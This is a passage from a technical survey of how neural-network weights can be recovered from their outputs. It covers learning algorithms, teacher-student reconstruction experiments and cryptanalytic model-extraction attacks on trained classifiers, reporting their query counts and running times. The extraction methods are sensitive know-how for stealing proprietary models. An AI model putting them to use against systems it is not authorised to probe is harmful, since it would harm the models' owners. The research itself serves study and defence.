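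One approach is to look for a single scale that suits every neuron, using a sequence of scales in which each is the kth power of the one before. For three neurons and a first scale of 0.1, the sequence is 0.1, 0.001, 0.000000001. If a scale doesn't work, at least two of its clusters merge at the next larger scale. With k neurons, this can happen at most k − 1 times, so either one of the first k scales works or all the neurons belong to one cluster. But the smallest scale may be extremely small, and the algorithm's running time is (d/ε) to the power k^(O(k)).

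Chen, Dou and colleagues reduce the complexity by looking for a scale that suits just one neuron. They order the neurons by position. Unless all the neurons lie close together, there is a wide gap somewhere, and the argument continues with the side that has fewer neurons. If those neurons are all very close to one another, the one next to the gap has a suitable scale. Otherwise, there is another gap among them, narrower than the first but still wide enough to divide them, and the argument continues with the smaller part. The number of remaining neurons at least halves each time, so the argument ends after about log₂ k steps. For eight neurons, ignoring constants, the scale shrinks with exponent 8³ = 512, whereas requiring a common scale could raise the exponent to 8⁷, about two million.

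### Learning the neurons in stages

The algorithm then finds the neurons in stages. It takes the k most prominent directions of each matrix and tries every direction on a fine grid in the space they span. Chen, Dou and colleagues prove that if the output weights in a cluster with a suitable scale don't nearly cancel, some grid direction is close to that of a neuron in the cluster. The algorithm represents the whole cluster by a single neuron with that direction and the sum of the cluster's output weights, subtracts it from the function, and repeats the procedure on what remains. It treats clusters whose output weights nearly cancel as zero. When the remaining neurons all lie close together, it replaces them with two neurons facing opposite ways.

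The algorithm isn't given the number of clusters each stage should find, the grid points that represent them, or their output weights. It therefore tries every combination and, at the end, tests all the resulting networks on fresh samples and keeps the best.

Subtracting an imperfect estimate leaves an error ξ, which the next stage can magnify to ξ^(1/m), where m is about k^(log k). If m were 10, an error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would become 10⁻¹⁰ after one stage and 0.1 after two. Finding one neuron per stage could take k stages, which would be no faster than looking for a common scale.

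Chen, Dou and colleagues therefore learn several clusters in the same stage, each at its own scale. To count the stages, they describe the process as a game played on a row of numbers that represent the gaps between neighbouring neurons. Each move replaces whole stretches of the row with single numbers, just as learning a cluster removes its neurons. Their strategy at least halves the number of remaining gaps every two moves, so the game ends after a number of moves proportional to log k.

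The running time and number of samples are both (d/ε)^(h(k)), where h(k) = k^(O(log² k)). For a fixed number k of neurons, this is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the exponent grows quickly with k. The guarantee still holds if the outputs contain random noise with mean zero and bounded variance, because the algorithm uses the samples only to estimate averages.

### Learning the function without finding neurons

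Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) reduce the required computation to (dk/ε)^(O(k)). Ignoring constants, the exponent for eight neurons falls from 8⁹, about 134 million, to 8. Their algorithm does not look for individual neurons, so it does not have to decide which ones belong together.

The algorithm estimates the moment tensors up to order 4k and finds the k directions in which the tensors are largest overall. Within the space spanned by these directions, it approximates the function by a polynomial whose degree is proportional to ε^(−4/3). If two neurons are so close that the samples are not enough to find the direction in which they differ, the space may omit that direction. Omitting it has much the same effect as merging the two neurons, and adds little error for the same reason.

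The difficulty is to prove that the omitted directions don't matter. The algorithm checks only moments of low order, while the function depends on moments of every order. A simple case with two terms shows why the low orders are enough. Let

M_t = w₁a₁ᵗ + w₂a₂ᵗ

where a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1. Then

M_(t+2) = (a₁ + a₂)·M_(t+1) − a₁a₂·M_t

so the first two values determine all the others. The coefficients are at most 2 and 1 in size, even if a₁ and a₂ nearly coincide. For example, weights of 1,000 and −1,000 on 0.501 and 0.5 give M₀ = 0, M₁ = 1, M₂ ≈ 1 and M₃ ≈ 0.75. Recovering a₁ and a₂ from these values would require great accuracy, because they are so close, but bounding the later values does not.

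With k terms, the first k values determine the rest in the same way. Diakonikolas and Kane use Schur polynomials, a family of symmetric polynomials with non-negative coefficients, to bound how much the later values can grow. If the first k values are at most η in size, M_t is at most C(t, k − 1)·(2k)ᵏ·η, where C(t, k − 1) is a binomial coefficient. This bound does not depend on the distances between the terms. They then extend the bound from numbers to tensors.

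The algorithm returns a polynomial, not a ReLU network, so its output contains no neurons to compare with the originals. Diakonikolas and Kane believe that a slower version, with k² in the exponent, could return a sum of slightly smoothed ReLUs, but they don't prove this. Even the faster version is far from practical. For five neurons, 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 10¹⁸ if the constant in the exponent is only 1.

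### Is polynomial time possible from samples?

An exponent proportional to k is close to the best possible for algorithms that use samples only to estimate averages of the output times some function of the input. Researchers call these correlational statistical query algorithms, though they do not choose inputs at which to query the network. They include gradient descent on the squared error, as well as the algorithms of Chen, Dou and colleagues and of Diakonikolas and Kane. According to Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), a 2020 result by Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis shows that every such algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) time, meaning at least d to a power proportional to k.

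Neurons can cancel in the low-order moment tensors, as they do in the four-neuron network whose matrix is zero. Eight neurons in a plane, with directions 22.5 degrees apart and output weights alternating between 1 and −1, have zero moment tensors at orders 2, 4 and 6. A learner that relies on the tensors therefore needs order 8 to detect anything beyond the network's linear part. With 100 inputs, the order-8 tensor has more than 300 billion distinct entries. Networks with more neurons can have cancellations at even higher orders.

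Chen, Klivans and Meka take these bounds, together with others that rest on unproven assumptions, as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm may exist for random samples. If so, queries would be fundamentally more powerful, because their own query algorithm is polynomial in both k and d. But the d^(Ω(k)) bound applies only to correlational algorithms. Another algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka, which is non-correlational, learns from samples in time polynomial in d, although exponential in 1/ε. Diakonikolas and Kane wrote in 2023 that they knew of no inherent obstacle to an algorithm polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, and described the question as open even for positive output weights.

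### Exact recovery of well-separated neurons

Other query algorithms recover the weights themselves, under the assumption that no two neurons are close. According to Chen, Klivans and Meka, Milli and colleagues (2019) assume that the weight vectors are linearly independent and that the angles between them are not too small. Daniely and Granot (2021) obtain a similar guarantee under a somewhat milder assumption and also treat networks with two hidden layers.

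If the weight vectors are linearly independent, different sets of active neurons always have different gradients. Two points on a line with the same gradient therefore have no kink between them, so binary search can always choose which half to examine by comparing gradients. Once it has isolated a kink, it can compute the change in gradient there exactly. But a network with more neurons than inputs cannot have linearly independent weight vectors, and without a lower limit on the separation between neurons, no bounded number of queries can recover every weight.

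*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover every weight of certain deep networks from queries. The activation function is a power tᵐ, where m is even and at least 4, rather than ReLU. The networks have no biases, their layers do not widen towards the output, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. These conditions make the network a convex function of its input, so the set of inputs whose output is below a given level is convex.

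The algorithm draws inputs at random from such a region and computes two matrices of averages. Because the power is even, reversing the sign of any one neuron's input leaves the distribution unchanged. Both matrices therefore take a simple form in the neurons' coordinates, and the algorithm compares them to find the neurons' directions. Once it has a layer's weights, it can work out which inputs to the whole network produce a chosen input to the next layer, and repeat the procedure there. It uses a different calculation, based on second derivatives, to recover the last hidden layer and the output weights.

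For a network with L layers of weights, the number of queries grows with d as d^(L² + O(L)). Treating the network as an arbitrary polynomial and fitting its coefficients would take about d^(m^(L−1)) queries, or d^256 when m = 4 and L = 5.

With a power activation, the network is a polynomial of some degree q along any line, so q + 1 values determine it completely. This removes the difficulty that the bump creates for ReLU. Close neurons remain a difficulty, and Tang and colleagues exclude them by limiting how nearly dependent the weight vectors in a layer may be. They also show that ordinary training might not recover the teacher. Even with one hidden layer and a student of the same size as the teacher, they construct cases in which the training error has a local minimum that does not match the teacher.

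## Experiments that recover a known network by training larger ones

Training often fails to recover a teacher even when the student has exactly the right number of neurons. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) trained 1,024 students with four hidden neurons each to imitate a deliberately difficult teacher with 16 inputs and four hidden neurons. Only two students copied the teacher exactly. Martinelli and colleagues then used the same amount of computing to train 128 students with 32 hidden neurons each, and 72 matched the teacher's function.

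A successful wide student achieves function recovery but not parameter recovery, because it has 28 more neurons than the teacher. Expand-and-Cluster is a method for removing the extra neurons so that the teacher's weights remain.

### Why students of the right size get stuck

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can end in a local minimum, where every small step makes the error larger. For example, two student neurons may both have moved to the same teacher neuron, leaving another unmatched.

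Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, find such minima in ReLU networks with two neurons and no biases. They assume unlimited Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal for the current input weights. If the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, some starting points lead both student neurons to the same teacher neuron, and more do so when the teacher's neurons are closer together. If the output weights have the same sign, there are no such minima and every student succeeds.

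With a finite data set, training can also push a student neuron's kink beyond the data, leaving the neuron either on or off at every data point. If it is off, it has no effect on the error and training can't bring it back. In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments with a single teacher neuron, this happened to student neurons that started at a wide angle to the teacher, and no student whose output weight started with the wrong sign succeeded.

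Sandbrink and colleagues found that in almost all settings, larger ReLU teachers were hardest to recover when their neurons all pointed in directions within a narrow cone. They compared these teachers with ones whose neurons pointed in directions as different as possible. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because the teachers in the cone also had different biases and all their output weights were positive. Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and tanh gave similar results. Raising the learning rate of the output weights, or lowering that of the biases, improved the success rates for all types of teacher.

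A simple count suggests why width helps. If each student neuron moved to one of four teacher neurons at random, four student neurons would cover all four teacher neurons 9 per cent of the time, and sixteen would do so 96 per cent of the time. Real training isn't random in this way, but Şimşek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by counting points in weight space. In a student of the teacher's size, the points with zero gradient but non-zero error that arise from reordering neurons far outnumber the perfect solutions, while the reverse is true in a moderately wider student.

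### What the surplus neurons do

If a ReLU student computes the teacher's function at every input, it must reproduce all the kinks in that function, so it has at least one neuron on each. Whatever the other neurons do must cancel out. Martinelli and colleagues list the forms this can take, shown here for ReLU:

- Duplicates share a teacher neuron's kink and direction, and their contributions add up to the teacher neuron's. For example, σ(z) + 2σ(z) copies 3σ(z).
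- Zero groups share a kink anywhere in the input space and cancel, as in 3σ(z) − 3σ(z). A single neuron with output weight zero also belongs here.
- Constant neurons have zero input weights, so they add the same amount at every input.
- Linear groups contain neurons that face opposite ways and have output weights that sum to zero, as in 2σ(z) − 2σ(−z) = 2z.
- Linear duplicates also face opposite ways, but together they copy a teacher neuron and add a linear term. For example, 5σ(z) − 2σ(−z) equals 3σ(z) + 2z.
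- Out-of-bounds neurons have their kinks outside the data, where each contributes either nothing or a linear function.

The network has no direct connection from input to output that could absorb a linear term, so the linear terms must cancel. The constants can go into c.

Şimşek and colleagues had proved that duplicates and zero groups are the only possibilities in networks without biases whose activation function is analytic and has no symmetries around zero. Their proof does not cover ReLU, which is not analytic and does have such symmetries. ReLU and leaky ReLU have the most symmetries of the functions that Martinelli and colleagues classify, because they allow both linear groups and positive scaling.

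The catalogue describes students that match the teacher exactly. A student with a small remaining error may also contain a cancelling pair. Such a pair resembles a zero group, but deleting it would change the output substantially.

The teacher's function fixes the total contribution of a group of duplicate neurons, but not how they divide it. In an example from *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), two student neurons with output weights 6.62 and 3.38 copy a teacher neuron with output weight 10. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) presents evidence that the starting weights determine the division early in training. In ReLU students learning a tanh-shaped target, the paper's formula predicted the neurons' shares with an error of 0.04 to 0.07, while assuming equal shares gave an error of 0.17 to 0.30.

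*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a Gaussian ReLU model, a single student neuron can learn the teacher while the contributions of all the redundant neurons vanish. Which neuron learns the teacher can depend on the initial scale of the weights, even if the scaling leaves every neuron's initial contribution unchanged.

Martinelli and colleagues demonstrate the clean-up on a ReLU student with 12 neurons and a teacher with four. The student's error is about 10⁻¹⁶, effectively zero. They merge the duplicates, delete the neurons with zero output weight and replace the out-of-bounds neurons with a linear function. Then they merge neurons that share a kink but face opposite ways, and reverse those that face the opposite way from the teacher's. Four neurons remain, and the linear terms left over from these steps sum to zero.

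### From several students to one network

Few students reach an error this small, so most contain only approximate duplicates, mixed with neurons that point in arbitrary directions. Expand-and-Cluster therefore compares several students. It requires the teacher's numerical outputs, such as class probabilities or the scores used to compute them, not just class labels.

The user first finds a suitable width by briefly training students of increasing width until one comes close to zero error. The user then trains several students, usually 10 or 20, at that width for as long as practical, each from different random starting weights.

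Next, a clustering algorithm groups the input weights of the first-layer neurons from all the students. It starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. For ReLU, distance depends only on the angle between input weights, because rescaling a neuron's output weights can undo any positive scaling of its input weights. Before clustering, the user reverses some weight vectors so that a chosen coordinate is positive in all of them. This groups neurons that share a kink even if they are active on opposite sides of it.

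Expand-and-Cluster stops joining neurons at the distance that gives the most big clusters. A cluster is big if its number of neurons is at least a set fraction of the number of students, such as half. The method discards smaller clusters and any whose neurons point in widely different directions. Constant neurons can form a cluster with such varied directions when the algorithm measures ordinary distance, because their input weights are all near zero.

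Each remaining cluster becomes one neuron, with input weights taken from the student with the lowest error. If that student has several neurons in the cluster, the new neuron's output weight is their sum. A linear regression then fits the remaining affine term (a linear function of the inputs plus a constant). This term corrects for neurons whose input weights and bias have the wrong sign. Finally, gradient descent fine-tunes the biases and then the whole network.

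Because Expand-and-Cluster fits an affine term, it doesn't determine on which side of its boundary each ReLU neuron is active. In an identifiable network, only one choice of sides leaves no linear remainder, but the procedure fits the remainder instead of searching for that choice.

### Why recurrence identifies the teacher's neurons

Two students that match the teacher must both have neurons on its kinks, but their surplus neurons can lie elsewhere. A zero group, for example, can lie anywhere without affecting the output, so its position depends on the student's random starting weights. In a high-dimensional input space, surplus neurons from different students are unlikely to point in the same direction by chance.

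Weights can recur across students for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and they can also differ between students' copies of the same teacher neuron. The latter happens with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, because the corner pixels have the same value in almost every image. The weights on these pixels hardly move from their random starting values. Martinelli and colleagues therefore ignore uninformative pixels when they cluster neurons.

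We also cannot tell from recurrence whether one student neuron has replaced two close teacher neurons. If training stops while the training error is larger than the small error that merging them causes, every student might have the same merged neuron, and it would recur as reliably as one that matches a single teacher neuron. Even when the students keep both neurons, clustering can separate them only if copies of the same neuron in different students are closer to each other than the two teacher neurons are.

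### Recovering small synthetic teachers

To test the method on difficult functions, Martinelli and colleagues built 150 teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons and between 2 and 32 inputs. Before scaling, each input weight was −1, 0 or 1, each output weight was −1 or 1, and the biases came from five evenly spaced values. Many neurons therefore had parallel boundaries, and the functions resembled checkerboards. Random weight vectors make the task easier because they tend to be nearly perpendicular.

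The students trained on 30,000 inputs. With students four times as wide as the teacher, Expand-and-Cluster recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, with a root mean square error of at most 10⁻¹⁴. In 111 of the 118, it found the right number of neurons. The other seven reconstructions had at most four extra neurons, which Martinelli and colleagues could classify as zero or constant neurons.

Recovery was hardest when the teacher had many neurons relative to its number of inputs. Some students in these harder cases were still improving slowly when training stopped, so the failures are partly due to limited computing time. For an easier teacher with four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero error, but students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons all led to an exact reconstruction.

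None of these 150 teachers used ReLU, and neither did the teacher in the comparison of 1,024 narrow and 128 wide students. They used the activation function g(x) = softplus(x) + sigmoid(4x), where the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve. Martinelli and colleagues chose g because it has no symmetries, so no sign flip or rescaling of a neuron's weights leaves its contribution unchanged. The 118 successes show that the method can work when the network's input-output behaviour determines each neuron completely. Apart from the student with 12 neurons, the evidence for ReLU comes from networks trained on images.

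### Recovering image classifiers

Martinelli and colleagues trained teachers with one hidden layer on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained students four times as wide to reproduce the teachers' ten outputs. The table gives the number of recovered neurons divided by the true number. GELU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, where ReLU is flat.

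| Activation function | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Tanh | 1.04 | 1.11 | not reported |
| Softplus | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| GELU | 1.08 | not reported | not reported |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.01 | not reported | not reported |
| ReLU | 1.12 | not reported | 1.92 |

The abstract of *Expand-and-Cluster* gives the excess in neurons as less than 10 per cent, but both ReLU results and three results on FashionMNIST exceed this. The ReLU teachers had 64 neurons each, so the method found about 72 on MNIST and about 123 on CIFAR-10. Symmetries alone probably don't explain the excess, since leaky ReLU has the same symmetries and the method's count for it on MNIST was within about 1 per cent of the true number.

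The teacher's neurons were nevertheless present among those recovered. On MNIST, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between a ReLU teacher neuron and its match was 0.00046, or 1.7 degrees. The worst match was about 7 degrees off. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 4 degrees. These figures ignore which way a neuron faces, since the method doesn't recover it. Someone who didn't know the teacher could not tell which 64 of the 123 neurons recovered on CIFAR-10 were the teacher's.

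The inputs didn't have to come from the teacher's own training data. When Martinelli and colleagues used FashionMNIST images to query a 64-neuron teacher trained on MNIST, they recovered a network with 1.11 times as many neurons as the teacher and similarly accurate weights.

### Deeper teachers and pruning

For deeper networks, Expand-and-Cluster recovers one layer at a time. After reconstructing the first hidden layer, the user fixes its input weights and trains new students on its outputs. The retraining also reveals some false neurons. If a neuron's bias differs greatly between students, it probably doesn't belong to the teacher, and the method removes it.

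Martinelli and colleagues applied this method to an MNIST teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, using 50 students three times as wide. The reconstruction had four extra neurons, all in the last hidden layer. Its error was about a thousand times smaller than that of similar-sized networks trained from random weights. An earlier version without retraining recovered two small synthetic networks with one or two extra neurons. It needed looser clustering thresholds for the later layers because the students' weights matched the teacher's less closely there.

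All these deep teachers used g, which is never exactly flat or linear over a range of inputs. Deep ReLU networks, however, can have dead and always-on neurons whose weights the function does not determine, so better training or clustering could not recover those weights from the outputs.

Martinelli and colleagues compared Expand-and-Cluster with three pruning methods, which shrink a trained student by removing weights or neurons. The teacher was an MNIST network with 128 tanh neurons, and each method was given a similar amount of computing. None of the pruning methods achieved both a low error and the right size. Two of them removed individual weights but never removed all the weights of any neuron. The third removed whole neurons, but its error was larger. Pruning normally aims for good performance on the original task, which a network can maintain without keeping the teacher's weights.

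### When a good fit hides the wrong weights

Expand-and-Cluster recovered MNIST teachers with up to 256 neurons but failed at 512. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the choice of inputs. The students matched the teacher on the 60,000 MNIST images they trained on, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but their error on FashionMNIST images, which they had not trained on, was about 5. Their weights were also wrong, with an average cosine distance of 0.715 from the teacher's, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

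A teacher with 512 neurons has about 407,000 weights and biases, so more queries might help. Beiser and colleagues first tripled the number of images by adding rotated, mirrored or noisy copies, but did not recover all the neurons with any of them. Noise that is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel tends to cancel out when a neuron adds up its 784 weighted inputs, so the inputs vary too little along the neuron's weight vector to show where its output bends.

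They had more success with one set of images in which the noise only brightened pixels and another in which it only darkened them. Such noise shifts all the pixels in the same direction and changes the sum much more. With 180,000 images in total, the cosine distance fell below one in a million for all 512 neurons.

The same approach worked when the teacher had trained on only 5,000 images and the students could use only those images and altered copies of them. Without altered copies, the method recovered teachers with up to 32 neurons. The one-sided noise raised this to 256. Beiser and colleagues reached 512 by also building new images from three-by-three grids of patches taken from existing ones.

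Beiser and colleagues used g throughout, not ReLU. But ReLU networks need informative inputs at least as much, because a ReLU neuron is exactly linear on either side of its kink. If all the inputs lie on one side, they contain no information about where the kink is.

### Do networks that agree also share weights?

Other researchers compare networks trained independently on the same task, with no teacher network to supply the correct weights. In *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026) trained networks with one or more hidden layers to approximate a few elementary mathematical functions, with and without noise. They found large groups of networks that were functionally indistinguishable but differed in the geometry of their weights. The networks also had redundant structure and a low effective rank, meaning the error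 responded strongly to only a few directions of change in the weights.

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which require two networks to compute exactly the same function. A ReLU network joins straight pieces, so it can only approximate a smooth curve, and moving the kinks slightly may barely change the error. Surplus neurons add further freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses that freedom to change a network's internal representation without changing its function, by adding duplicate neurons and neurons with zero output weight.

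Agreement on predicted classes is an even weaker test. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 independently trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) gave the same prediction on 99.2 per cent of test cases on average, despite large barriers between their weights, meaning that the error rose on the way from one network's weights to another's. Unless the neurons have been matched first, a difference in their order alone can create a barrier, so barriers do not prove that the networks differ in any other way.

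*FlowGenesis* (2026) does match the neurons before comparing weights. Its recurrent networks, which feed their neurons' outputs back into the network, agreed on 90 to 92 per cent of FashionMNIST predictions, and their recurrent weights had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.45. On CIFAR-10, networks of different initial sizes agreed on only 55 to 57 per cent of predictions, but their weight similarity was about 0.41 to 0.42. In these networks, weight similarity is a poor indicator of how closely the predictions agree.

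## Reconstructing trained networks by queries

Cryptographers have reconstructed trained ReLU networks without training any student networks. They query a network near its kinks and calculate each neuron's weights from the outputs. A successful attack is evidence that the network's behaviour fixes its weights up to the trivial symmetries, and that a feasible number of queries is enough to find them. Failed attacks show which neurons affect the outputs too little for their weights to be recovered.

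### From kinks to weights

The attacks recover the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, the jump in slope at a kink gives the direction of one neuron's input weights. Once the investigator knows the whole layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat these as the inputs to a smaller network. The second layer's kinks, which are bent in the original input space, are straight in these new coordinates.

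The second-layer neuron from earlier, σ(σ(x₁) + 2σ(x₂) − 1), has its kink on the line a₁ + 2a₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the first layer. Where x₂ is negative, the jump contains only the weight on a₁, so the investigator must also find a point on the kink where x₂ is positive. To recover all of a neuron's weights, an attack needs a set of points on its kink such that every neuron in the previous layer is active at one or more of them. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why deeper layers take longer.

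The investigator doesn't know in advance which layer a kink belongs to. As Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, the attacks calculate a candidate weight vector at each point as if the kink belonged to the current layer. Points on the same kink of that layer give matching vectors, but points from deeper layers rarely do, so the largest groups of matching vectors correspond to the layer's neurons.

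This leaves the side on which each neuron is active, which cryptographers call its sign. If the layers don't widen, the sign can often be tested exactly by changing the network's input so that only one neuron in the layer receives a different input. If the output stays the same, the neuron is off on that side. In a layer wider than the ones before it, such a change usually doesn't exist. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore tried all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n neurons.

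In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a polynomial-time statistical test. They step off the kink in both directions, choosing the step to which the target neuron responds most strongly. The target adds to the change in the output only on its active side, so the output should change more there. Chen, Dong and colleagues explain in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that in a layer of d neurons, each of the others is expected to respond about 1/√d as strongly as the target. With 100 neurons, that is a tenth each, and the total change in the layer is about 1.4 times as large on the active side. A single comparison can still be wrong, so the test takes a majority vote over many points on the kink.

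### Reconstruction from numerical outputs

Rolnick and Körding showed in 2019 how kinks and their bends reveal the weights of a deep network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then treated the problem as cryptanalysis. According to Foerster and colleagues, Carlini's team recovered 100,480 parameters of a network with one hidden layer using about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. A three-layer network with 1,110 parameters took about 228,000 queries, or 200 per parameter. The largest network they tested with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters, and all their networks were trained on random data.

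Foerster and colleagues compared the running times of the two sign-finding methods on a laptop processor. They put the exhaustive search at about 36 hours for a layer of 25 neurons and about two months for a layer of 30. The statistical test took 5 seconds for the smaller layer and 7 seconds for the larger. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used this test on a much larger network, with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, and reported finding the signs in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they did not test recovering the weight directions, so this was not a full reconstruction.

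Foerster and colleagues combined both steps and reconstructed an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Almost all the time went into finding the weight directions, since the signs were now quick to find. The table gives the time and number of queries they needed for single layers of MNIST networks, averaged where they repeated the attack.

| Hidden layers | Layer attacked | Time | Queries |
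|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of width 64 (two training runs) | second | 8 and 77 minutes | 3.05 and 4.9 million |
| 3 of width 16 | second | 31 minutes | 9.7 million |
| 3 of width 16 | third | 19 hours | 44 million |
| 8 of width 16 | second | 8 minutes | 0.5 million |
| 8 of width 16 | fourth | 6 of 16 neurons after 36 hours | not reported |
| 8 of width 16 | eighth | no neurons after 36 hours | not reported |

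The third layer of width 16 has only 272 weights and biases, so the attack used about 160,000 queries for each weight or bias. Training on a real task makes networks harder to reconstruct. In a network trained on random data, the attack took about two minutes on the second layer of width 64. Foerster and colleagues found that more of the weights in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are near zero and that many neurons are rarely active, so inputs that activate them are hard to find.

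Chance also affects how well the attack works. Of four attacks on the second layer of the network with three hidden layers, three took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 neurons wrong. The fourth took 54 seconds and got them all right.

The times in the table are for finding the weights to 32-bit precision. Refining them to 64 bits took up to 33 times as long, but Foerster and colleagues could recover later layers without this step.

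A single wrong sign in one layer prevents recovery of the next layer and substantially changes the function. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing the sign of one neuron in the second layer lowered the accuracy relative to the original network to 0.945, and reversing 28 lowered it to 0.268. Foerster and colleagues therefore try both signs for every doubtful neuron and discard the combinations that produce errors in the next layer. They found at most ten such neurons in their test networks, so there were at most 1,024 combinations to try.

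### Class labels alone

Users of a classifier often see only the predicted class. An investigator can then observe the network only along the boundary between two classes. This boundary is flat except where it crosses a kink in the network's function, and there it bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, explain how these bends reveal the weights.

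On each side of a bend, the labels give the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but not the size of the gradient. Suppose these directions are (0, 1, 0) on one side and (1, 1, 0) on the other. The neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of the two, so it lies in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. At another bend on the same kink, the directions might be (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which puts the vector in the plane where the second coordinate is zero. The two planes meet along (1, 0, 0), so that is the direction of the weight vector.

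The first attack of this kind, in 2024, needed exponential time and worked only on limited types of network. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented an attack on general fully connected ReLU networks. They claimed it takes polynomial time, which depends on a search finding every neuron's kink reasonably often.

### Neurons that never switch

Ito and colleagues tested this assumption on networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer. They trained five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, with average accuracies of 94.7 and 84.8 per cent. They then measured how often each neuron was on for Gaussian random inputs. In each layer, they looked at the neurons that were closest to being always on or always off. The chance that a random input put such a neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with the layer's depth.

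Such neurons are hard to find because the search starts from pairs of random inputs. If a neuron is on with probability p, two inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). For a neuron that is off once in a million inputs, this happens for about two pairs in a million. Ito and colleagues found that each neuron's share of a million bends was roughly proportional to this probability. A different input distribution might switch some of these neurons more often, but the investigator would have to know which one to use.

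Missing a neuron that is practically always off does no harm, because it contributes nothing to the output. Missing one that is practically always on distorts the reconstruction of the next layer, much as an omitted variable distorts a regression. The missed neuron's output varies with the outputs of other neurons, so the calculation attributes part of its effect to them.

To measure the distortion, Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and recovered neurons in the tenth. The error in the weight directions (one minus the cosine of the angle) fell as they used more bends, but then levelled off. Wider networks had smaller errors. Their fitted trends imply that the error falls 22-fold for MNIST and 66-fold for Fashion-MNIST as the width grows from 16 to 256. But an attacker cannot choose the width, and cannot remove the remaining error by collecting more data.

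Their remedy is to recover always-on neurons from the layer after them. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are outputs that the investigator can already compute, p = σ(a₁ + 2a₂ + 1) is always on, and q is a known neuron in the same layer as p. A neuron in the next layer switches where q + 3p = 5. Since p never switches off, this is the same as

q + 3a₁ + 6a₂ = 2

The investigator can compute q, a₁ and a₂ at each point on the kink and fit this equation. The coefficients 3 and 6 give the direction of p's weights, (1, 2). They do not give p's bias, but the rebuilt network doesn't need it. The network passes a₁ + 2a₂ to the next layer without applying a ReLU, so that layer's bias can absorb the constant.

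If several neurons are always on, the attack gets a different mixture of their weight vectors from each neuron in the next layer. Enough mixtures determine the space that the vectors span, but not the vectors. Grillo and Montúfar's example has the same freedom, since two always-on neurons can mix without changing the function. So the attack can recover the function here, but not the parameters.

Ito and colleagues tested the remedy on MNIST networks of widths 64, 128 and 256, whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons. It gave the right number of neurons each time, and the recovered space differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The rebuilt network is guaranteed to be right only while these neurons stay on. If each of the 13 switches off for at most one input in a million, the guarantee covers at least 99.9987 per cent of inputs. Ito and colleagues assumed that the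 investigator can locate bends without error, and they leave open whether the method works with realistic numerical noise.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out every step using labels alone, which they believe is a first for trained deep networks. Carlini and colleagues had tested the sign step on trained networks only with access to the network's internal states, and their method needed 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron. The new method reuses the bends that gave the weight directions. On a neuron's active side, the gradient includes the neuron's own contribution, so the angle between its weight vector and the perpendicular to the class boundary varies more from bend to bend. Using this difference, with 50 bends per neuron, the method found the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons in an MNIST network with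 five hidden layers of width 128. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the directions perpendicular to the boundary, and reports more accurate votes than the earlier sign test.

The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of width 16, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron that was not dead or almost dead. The rebuilt networks gave the same label as the originals for over 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, which were Gaussian noise rather than images.

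### Unknown architecture and partial reconstruction

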